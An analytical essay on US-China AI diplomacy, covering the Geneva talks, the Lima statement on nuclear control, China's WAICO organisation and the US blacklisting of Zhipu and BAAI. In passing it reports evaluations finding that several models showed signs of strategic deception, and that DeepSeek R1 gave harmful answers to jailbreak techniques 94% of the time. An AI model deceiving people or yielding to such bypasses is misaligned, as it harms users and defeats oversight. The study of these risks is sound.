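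The essay describes American and Chinese experts disagreeing about more than chips. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, and some thought China was already ahead in regulating it. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, show that their training data was legal and pass safety tests, while American companies had only voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive the next election. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the Chinese experts' doubts about it were reasonable.

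### Why Geneva achieved so little

The American accounts, and Beijing's choice of Yang to lead its delegation, fit the view that China wanted chips more than safety, but Beijing never had to choose between them. An offer of chips in return for a specific safety measure would have tested its priorities, but Washington had ruled out any negotiation over the controls. Chinese officials could therefore complain about the controls without losing a possible deal, and governments usually put their objections to a policy on record whatever else they want.

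The Diplomat argued at the time for easing the chip controls in return for a credible Chinese commitment to AI safety. Such a commitment, it argued, would remove many of Washington's stated reasons for the controls, and Chinese laboratories could use the extra computing power to test their models. But a chip bought for testing can also train a stronger model, and Washington would have had no way to tell which use a laboratory had chosen.

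The chip controls may instead have blocked cooperation by making Chinese officials suspicious. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He helped design the controls and still defends them, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the distrust. However, he was describing how Chinese officials react to American proposals in general, and Beijing was wary of arms control long before 2022.

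The controls also can't explain the Chinese view that runaway AI was a remote problem. Sullivan says China's leaders were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was near, so they found talk of losing control of AI abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this. He thinks China understood the risks and was behind because it lacked computing power, whatever it said about its strategy. On Sullivan's account, the delegations would have had little to agree on about extreme risks even without the chip dispute. But if Remler is right, the Chinese had a reason to play down the danger, since taking it seriously might have meant accepting limits while they were behind.

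MacCarthy and Schonander favour the third explanation, a mismatch of delegations. They say the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The contrast looks less sharp in the published attendee lists, since China sent the regulator that runs its model tests and diplomats led both delegations. However, a delegation's leader has considerable influence over what it discusses, and Yang's job was relations with the United States.

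The controls partly caused this mismatch. Beijing regarded American restrictions on Chinese AI and American worries about AI risk as one subject, so it sent people who could discuss both, while Washington wanted to keep them separate. Better preparation could have revealed this difference before May, but might not have resolved it, because neither government had an agency in charge of such talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both governments still lacked the necessary offices in 2026.

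The Geneva talks produced nothing, probably mainly because preparation was poor and China was not very worried about losing control of AI. The chip dispute made a difficult meeting worse. This judgement relies heavily on accounts from Americans who were defending their own policies or performance. No Chinese participant has given a comparably detailed account, and a Chinese version might describe an American team that lectured China on safety while refusing to discuss the chip controls that China had come to raise.

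### Nuclear talks broken off, AI talks kept

Two months after Geneva, on 17 July 2024, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also cut off military and climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. China is willing to stop talks about a shared danger over a separate dispute.

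However, the nuclear talks were already failing. In June, Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that China had declined to arrange a second meeting and given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks. Taiwan may have given Beijing a convenient reason to end talks it did not want.

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, and they agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese summary in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Wang also told Sullivan that the United States should stop its "economic and technological suppression" of China. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan confirmed that the two sides were working towards another round and said that Washington would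 go on restricting advanced technology.

The Chinese officials knew that more controls were coming. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024), the two sides discussed the chip restrictions at length during Sullivan's visit, while American officials were negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese over a new round for the autumn. If denial had made even talking unacceptable to Beijing, this was a natural time to refuse, since it had just broken off one set of talks and the coming controls gave it a new reason to break off another.

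One explanation for the difference is that Beijing objects more to arms for Taiwan than to chip controls. Another is that it had more to gain from the AI talks. In the nuclear talks, the Americans wanted more openness about an arsenal that China was expanding, which offered Beijing very little. In the AI talks, Chinese officials could at least argue against the controls. McGuire says the Chinese government had long wanted an AI dialogue because it hoped to gain access to technology. On his account, denial gave China a reason to talk, but China's aim was to get the restrictions eased.

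### Why the Lima statement succeeded

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, and affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made this commitment publicly in 2022, and a State Department official had urged China to match it in early May 2024. The Diplomat noted that month that Beijing had still said nothing on the question. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the Lima statement the most significant advance from the bilateral effort and considers the other results modest.

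Beijing was slow to agree to a statement that hardly anyone would dispute. Sullivan told the journalist Bob Davis, in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), that it was the "lowest of low hanging fruit" and still took a year of persuasion after Woodside. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. By Sullivan's dates, negotiations began about six months before Geneva, so the talks there may have helped but did not start the process.

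The delay had a cause unrelated to chips. Sullivan (2026) explains in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. This was a small but real sacrifice, and the only clear one China made at any of the four meetings.

The statement otherwise required very little of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a trade, because each government already wanted humans in control for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement was not binding, and it left both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, for example to analyse warnings of an attack. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University scholar who wants to build on the Lima statement, considers a complete ban on AI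 in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

The Lima statement did not affect the AI race either, since a Chinese laboratory could train the same models after it as before. Both countries stood to benefit regardless of who was ahead, because each would suffer from a nuclear launch by the other that no human had ordered. The subject also suited a summit, because the two presidents could settle it in one sentence without waiting for experts to agree on how to test a model.

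The same chip controls were in force at the Geneva and Lima meetings, and by Lima Beijing knew that another round was near. Denial therefore does not explain why Geneva failed and Lima succeeded. The Lima agreement is evidence against the claim that China will agree to nothing on AI while Washington denies it chips. It does not support the claim that weakness makes China concede either, because China would have wanted humans to control American nuclear weapons even if it had been level or ahead in AI. McGuire doubts that Lima can serve as a model. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military field where both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of AI.

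Sixteen days later, on 2 December, the Commerce Department issued its new controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. Beijing had already required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. Sullivan calls China's retaliation for the chip controls cautious and "quite manageable".

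China responded to the chip controls by banning mineral exports to the United States, but it did not withdraw from the Lima statement on AI. Withdrawing would have hurt China's reputation without putting pressure on Washington, whereas the minerals ban directly affected American companies. This is some evidence that China limits its response to the chip controls to trade. The evidence would be stronger if the Lima statement had given the United States something valuable that China could take away.

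### Why no second round followed

The second round that Wang and Sullivan had agreed on never took place. It is unclear why the governments did not hold it before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. They may have run out of time, as they had needed six months to arrange the Geneva talks and now had less than five. After the election on 5 November, Beijing also had good reason to wait for the new president, and the December controls probably made a meeting less likely.

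After January the main obstacle was in Washington. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but that they had a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. In May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the AI race would take everything.

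Beijing had agreed to another round of talks while chip controls were in force, and the Trump administration did not pursue it. The two-year gap is therefore poor evidence that the controls made China unwilling to talk.

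## China's own institutions for governing AI

While official talks with Washington lapsed between 2024 and 2026, China was setting up its own AI organisation in Shanghai. Critics of the chip controls can read this as China turning away from cooperation with the United States because it was denied technology. If they are right, China's plans for new institutions should advance when the United States tightens its controls and slow when it relaxes them.

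### One day after the chip rule

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and lending abroad. The US Commerce Department had widened its chip export controls the day before. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, 2023), states China's opposition to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" and to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development.

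The rule can't have caused the initiative, which came only a day later. Officials had to draft eleven proposals and get them approved, and the date of the forum was already fixed. The state newspaper Global Times still linked the two, writing that the initiative came as Washington was intensifying its "arbitrary restrictions" on AI chips. China's direct reply to the rule was a separate Commerce Ministry statement demanding that Washington drop the restrictions.

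Beijing could have been reacting to a rule it expected, since Reuters had reported on 2 October that American officials had told China to expect new curbs that month. The Bletchley summit, then two weeks away, explains the timing at least as well, because China had reason to publish its own proposals before other governments agreed on theirs.

The initiative's wording is better evidence than its date, since the first broad controls were already a year old by then. It does not name the United States or chips, but the phrase about coercive measures almost certainly refers to them. But most of the initiative has nothing to do with denial. It proposes testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control and protecting personal data. It also calls for giving developing countries a greater say and supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

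### From the United Nations to Shanghai

China then turned to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI, on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution. The United States supported it, as China had supported the American resolution on safe AI in March. The Chinese resolution calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. Beijing could use that phrase against export controls, but Washington could accept it because the resolution was not binding.

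China then worked with Zambia to found a group of friendly countries at the United Nations to promote the subject. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping of Asian and European states, welcomed both the resolution and the group, according to GMT8 Press (2025). India is a member of the organisation but is not among the states that issued the declaration, which Geopolitechs published.

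Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. In his speech he complained of a shortage of chips and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". One of its 13 articles is on safety, and proposes sharing information about risks, preparing for emergencies, and creating a system for testing AI. Another suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments.

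These proposals can be compared with what Washington was doing at the time.

| Date | China's step | Recent US action |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Widened the chip controls the day before |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | No broad new chip rule since October 2023 |
| 26 July 2025 | Action Plan and proposal for WAICO | Assured Nvidia in mid-July that it would license the H20 |
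| 1 November 2025 | Xi promotes WAICO at an Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea | Agreed on 30 October to suspend the wider Entity List rule |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement | Lifted a short ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models on 30 June |

Only the 2023 initiative closely followed a new chip control. China proposed WAICO just after winning some relief, and Xi promoted it two days after he and President Trump agreed to a trade truce. Preparations continued through early 2026, when Washington began to consider licences for the H200.

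This is evidence against the idea that China creates each new institution in response to a new restriction. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the controls as a whole, because China was barred from buying the best chips throughout. A government that expected the controls to last would have had no reason to abandon a long-term plan over a few licences.

### What WAICO can do

WAICO had 38 founding members by August 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). A slightly earlier list of 37 appears in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. It includes 16 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and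 Iran have joined. No close American ally has, and China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI.

The agreement enters into force after three countries ratify it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported four days later that China was the first founding member to approve it and that the organisation was not yet fully operational.

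The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) gives the fullest description of the agreement. WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so if all 38 ratify, 26 can hold a meeting and 18 can carry a vote. These rules give China no veto. Members pay contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments.

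WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building capacity, aligning national rules and technical standards, and developing open-source AI. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks collectively, but its listed functions don't include inspecting laboratories or restricting models. SESEC describes WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations, with no separate priority for safety.

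The organisation therefore commits China to shared principles, the second level of cooperation. Because its functions include sharing best practice, it could reach the third level if its members began to exchange warnings about dangerous systems. Magliveras suggests that it might also produce binding rules, but they would cover China and not the United States, the other country with the strongest models.

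WAICO could still do some good for safety. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, notes in its 2026 paper *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that the safety rules of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, it would protect the many countries that use them. She adds that little is known about how WAICO will work or what projects it will run.

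### Chips, poor countries and the rules

Chinese officials mostly describe WAICO as a service to developing countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as an answer to the Global South's call. He also says that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", plainly referring to the United States. Economic Daily's *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, gives two reasons for the organisation: the rules on AI are fragmented, and developing countries have too little say in them.

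Resentment of technology denial appears more openly in other Chinese writing. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese argument that the world must choose between a path based on WAICO and openness and an American path based on export controls. It is hard to tell from such texts whether the controls caused China's policy or only gave it a good argument for the policy. A government recruiting poorer countries would want to contrast itself with a rival that restricts technology, even if it had decided to recruit them years before the controls.

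China's interest in governing AI predates the US chip controls. In its AI development plan of July 2017, the State Council said China should take an active part in the global governance of AI. The World Internet Conference began as a Chinese event in 2014 and became an international organisation based in Beijing in July 2022, three months before the first broad controls. It has since proposed a system for AI safety centred on the United Nations. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Arindrajit Basu (2026) describes a later shift in Chinese diplomacy from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance.

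China also has a commercial motive. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the spread of Chinese rules and standards lowers barriers for Chinese companies selling AI abroad and raises costs for American ones. Blablová expects that adopting Chinese models will also lead countries to adopt Chinese standards. Many countries already use the models. Stanciuc reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma in 2026. China would have had reason to promote these exports even without chip controls.

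China's offers so far also fit an effort to court poorer countries. Xi promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Blablová thinks WAICO is mostly a framework for work that China was already doing with individual countries. The chip controls may limit what China can offer, because a shortage would leave it few chips to spare for its partners.

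US technology denial has probably done more to attract members to WAICO than to make China found it. None of WAICO's members was among the close allies that would have received easy terms under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In June 2026, a month before the signing, Washington barred all non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, then reversed the ban within three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union lost access days after Anthropic offered it. Blablová says such changes may make China look like the more predictable partner. Most of the founding members must have been considering membership before June, so the episode can explain little of their decision to sign, but it gave undecided countries a new reason to join.

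One change in China's policy does fit the denial explanation. In 2023 Beijing wanted a new AI institution within the United Nations, but by 2025 it was proposing one outside the UN. Two more years of controls may have persuaded Chinese leaders that they needed an organisation where Washington could not obstruct them. But there are other possible reasons. The two bodies that the UN created in August 2025, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, cannot make binding rules. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had also given China a cheap, open model to offer members of its own organisation.

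### Institutions China built without technology denial

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank suggests that China would have built something like WAICO even without US technology denial. Xi proposed the bank in October 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members. It lends for roads, power stations and other infrastructure, and nobody had denied China the technology to build them. China had plenty of money and wanted more influence over international development lending.

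However, China had been denied a larger say in existing institutions. Governments agreed in 2010 to raise its share of the vote at the International Monetary Fund from about 4% to about 6%, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. China is also outside the G7, which drew up principles for advanced AI in 2023, and the network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped to launch in 2024. Exclusion from such groups may have contributed more to the founding of WAICO than the denial of chips did. Cai Cuihong's complaint about American frameworks is consistent with this.

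The International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-led body for settling disputes, is a more recent example and has even less to do with technology. In Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, two months before Li proposed WAICO, 33 countries signed the agreement to create it. Pakistan, Indonesia and Cambodia joined both this organisation and WAICO. SESEC cites the World Data Organization in Beijing as another parallel. China seems to have a general policy of founding international bodies on its own territory, and AI is one of several fields in which it has done so.

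Denial does not always lead China to build a rival institution. After its failed application to the Missile Technology Control Regime, China did not found its own missile regime. It had little to gain from one, since it mainly wanted to end sanctions and be free to export. In space, by contrast, China had rockets and a lunar programme to offer partners in its lunar station. These few cases suggest that China builds institutions where it has something to offer other countries, whether or not the US has denied it the technology.

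The bank also shows that a Chinese institution can work closely with Western ones. Britain, Germany and France joined it despite American objections, and it financed most of its first projects together with the World Bank and other established lenders. WAICO has not attracted such members. The agreement allows any state to join, but Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters care little about Western countries and that the European Union will stay out because it has its own AI law.

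### Beside Washington or instead of it

China continued to take part in other forums as it built its own. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. It also presented a new Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment found that this body's main task was to represent China abroad. A year later, China and the United States both endorsed the voluntary declaration of the New Delhi summit.

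At the United Nations, the United States has been more reluctant than China to support international governance of AI. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the new scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China voted in favour, as it had promised in its Action Plan to support the panel.

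China gave up almost nothing by supporting the panel, which can report on dangerous models but can't stop anyone from building them. Voting for the panel also wins a country favour with the developing countries that want it. China's record in these forums is good evidence that denial has not made China unwilling to talk or state principles. But the record is little help in judging whether China would accept limits, because no summit or UN body has asked it to.

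China has also continued to deal with Washington directly. It agreed to official AI talks in May 2026, while it was preparing WAICO, and the two governments announced their dialogue in September, two months after the signing in Shanghai. WAICO could not have replaced that dialogue, because only the United States could warn China about an American model that had escaped control or agree to hold back American laboratories.

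The organisation could still affect the terms on which China cooperates. Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the United Nations. If American negotiators proposed limits that Beijing disliked, Chinese officials could reply, as they did in Geneva, that such rules belonged in a wider forum. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 adds in the same CEIAS collection that China need not replace existing forums. Its partners could learn Chinese approaches in WAICO and then argue for them elsewhere.

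Washington may do more than Beijing to turn WAICO into a rival bloc. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI models and minerals. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they would be excluded from the coalition if they also joined China's. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) quotes the draft's argument that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Stanciuc notes that the draft did not name China or WAICO and that officials had not yet sent it.

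Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both coalitions, so such a letter would have little immediate effect. But it would discourage other American partners from joining WAICO, where their experts could have introduced Western methods of safety testing. Kenya already belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, so it could pass testing methods between them as long as neither Washington nor Beijing made it choose.

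## Chinese AI safety groups on the US blacklist

The chip controls cover all of China, so there is no unaffected Chinese laboratory for comparison. But Washington adds organisations to the Entity List by name, and in early 2025 it added two that had taken part in international work on AI safety: Zhipu AI, a company now called Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. If a listing makes Chinese laboratories less careful, or less willing to deal with foreigners, these two should have changed more than comparable organisations that stayed off the list.

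### The two listings

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Nobody enforces these promises, but they came closer to limiting a developer's own AI than anything the Chinese government had signed by then.

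In March 2024 the academy hosted the International Dialogue on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists drew up red lines for AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that several Chinese panellists at the academy's conference that June welcomed the idea of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

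The Commerce Department listed Zhipu and nine affiliates on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. To justify this, it stated in the Federal Register (2025) that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research. The department listed the academy on 25 March. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy and a second organisation had sought American items to support military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence. Neither notice gives evidence for the military claims or mentions safety work.

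Sellers now need a licence to send Zhipu or the academy anything that US export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default. The academy's restrictions are stricter because they also cover some products made outside the United States.

Both listings are unconditional denial, since neither notice said what would end them. A listed organisation can ask to be removed, but the committee of government departments that runs the list must agree unanimously, while adding an organisation takes only a majority vote. The US government sometimes removes organisations to encourage cooperation. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, it removed three Indian nuclear organisations to make energy cooperation with India easier. It could therefore offer to remove a Chinese laboratory in return for a safety measure.

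Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign the safety pledge in Seoul, later became the first Chinese developer of large language models on the Entity List, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. That sequence may have looked discouraging in China. Signing did not protect Zhipu, but there is no evidence that it caused the listing. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) linked the decision to the company's closeness to the Chinese government, which may also have made Zhipu a natural choice to send to Seoul. Washington also has a good reason not to exempt signatories, because a company could then supply the Chinese army and avoid being listed by signing a pledge that nobody checks.

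### What Zhipu and the academy did next

Zhipu rejected the decision on the day it took effect. In a statement, the company said that the listing had no factual basis, that it did not rely on American models, and that it would keep competing abroad (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, Reuters).

The academy said it was "shocked" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*) and demanded that Washington withdraw the decision (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). It also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). The academy used its safety record to argue against the listing and did not threaten to end its safety work. This suggests that it still valued its foreign contacts, though the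 record was also the best argument it had.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Zhipu had promised to publish one but is not among them. The US added Zhipu to the Entity List less than four weeks before the deadline, which could explain the failure, but Zhipu might well have failed to publish anyway, since many companies outside the Entity List did too. IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, are missing from METR's list, as are 01.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that joined the commitments during the Paris summit.

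01.AI and MiniMax joined a pledge that Western governments had organised. They did so less than a month after Washington blacklisted the only Chinese company that had already signed it. The listing evidently did not deter them, although signing required little of them.

Zhipu also became somewhat more open. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu a failing grade. Five months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that the company had shared more than in the previous edition. The index rewards voluntary policies and disclosures, so it may undervalue what Chinese companies do to pass compulsory tests.

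The academy kept some of its foreign contacts. One of its researchers contributed to a safety report that the World Internet Conference released in November 2025, almost eight months after the listing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project (China Daily, 2025). The listed academy has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These partners were British and Singaporean, so the examples don't show whether it kept its American contacts.

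### Organisations that stayed off the list

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is the closest match for the academy, and DeepSeek is a reasonable match for Zhipu. Neither was on the Entity List in 2025.

The Shanghai laboratory's safety work was more visible than the academy's. In July 2025 it tested 18 large language models for seven kinds of frontier risk. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several would deceive people strategically. Leading American developers have reported similar problems. The academy has tested models too, but Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of such Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

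DeepSeek received the same failing grade as Zhipu in July 2025. The Foreign Affairs article cites US government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. It gave harmful answers 94% of the time when tested with standard techniques for bypassing safety controls, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, but it was one of 17 companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, that signed a Chinese version. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised that pledge.

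The unlisted institute therefore did more than the listed one, but the unlisted company did no better than its listed counterpart. Even a consistent pattern would prove little with four organisations. If the listings had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the two listed organisations, Zhipu and the academy, would rank lowest on safety effort.

Washington also did not choose its targets at random. If it tends to list organisations that are close to the Chinese government, those organisations may approach safety differently for reasons unrelated to the list. DeepSeek and the Shanghai laboratory were also under the general chip controls, so the comparison can only show what a listing adds to those controls. It can reasonably rule out a very large effect, since neither Zhipu nor the academy abandoned safety work or cut off all foreigners in 2025.

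### Why Chinese experts built a safety institute

The academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing bodies that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Chinese experts launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

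The computer scientist Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying were prominent in building it. Singer and colleagues studied hundreds of Chinese documents, did dozens of interviews and concluded that these experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe. Yao told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He was speaking in China, at an event with strong official backing, so the warning was not only for foreigners.

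The experts' plan for an institute grew out of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own. Chinese scientists who already feared advanced AI now had a model to copy and a new group of institutes to join. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute. Forming a network instead let the government avoid choosing between them.

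The government probably had a different motive. Singer and colleagues think it supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while its priority at home was economic growth. The association has no known staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website seems to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name, but after it in the Chinese name.

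Fear of catastrophe and a wish to take part in international discussions would both have existed without the chip controls. American policy did influence the association, but mainly because Washington had created an institute that gave the Chinese experts an example. This is good evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety has domestic sources. It is weaker evidence of a willingness to restrain Chinese laboratories, because the association does not test models or set binding rules for companies, although at its launch it did call for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence.

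Six weeks after the launch, the Commerce Department blacklisted the academy, a member of the association. The same department houses the American safety institute, now CAISI, which would have been the association's natural partner. Singer and colleagues warned that the listing could make contact with the association's members harder. They also mentioned obstacles unrelated to the list, including the Trump administration's lack of interest in safety in early 2025.

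### The World Internet Conference's safety report

A second example, closer to the Chinese regulator, is the World Internet Conference's AI committee, an international group affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. In November 2026 the committee released a report on frontier AI safety and governance. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the report uses "Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments", and takes it as a sign that China is ready to look beyond censorship to cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI.

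Beijing probably did not prepare the report for Washington, although it appeared in the month of the Shenzhen summit. The World Internet Conference (2026) said in March that its drafting team was already consulting experts on the framework, and that it planned a series of annual reports, starting at that year's conference in Wuzhen. Beijing did not agree to official talks with Washington until May. The committee had also covered frontier risks in its 2025 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

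Foreigners were clearly part of the intended audience. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) reports about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions at the conference, which ended on 5 November. A report written partly for foreigners may describe dangers that Chinese regulators do little about.

The AI safety governance framework that the Chinese authorities updated in September 2025 is closer to Chinese policy. It warns that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and could copy itself beyond human control. It also acknowledges that open models make it easier for misuse to spread. That admission is awkward for China because its leading companies publish their models' weights, and a government that cared only about its image abroad would have had little reason to include it.

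### Safety at home and work with Americans

These documents are evidence about whether China wants safe AI at home. Its willingness to work with Americans and its ability to do so are separate questions, and a listing could affect each differently.

There is no sign that the listings reduced Beijing's interest in safety at home. In April 2025, a month after Washington listed the academy, the Communist Party's top leaders held a Politburo study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. Concern probably grew mainly because the models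 had become much stronger in the meantime.

However, Beijing's aims for AI safety are partly political. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six AI risks in the Cyberspace Administration's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was the threat to China's political system from rumours and hostile content. Chen also cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that finding and exploiting software flaws was becoming much faster. American AI can therefore give China a reason to strengthen its own defences, and China's lack of access to Mythos may add to that reason.

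Beijing did not become more willing to accept American proposals as this concern grew. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both Chen's essay and Beijing's refusal. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

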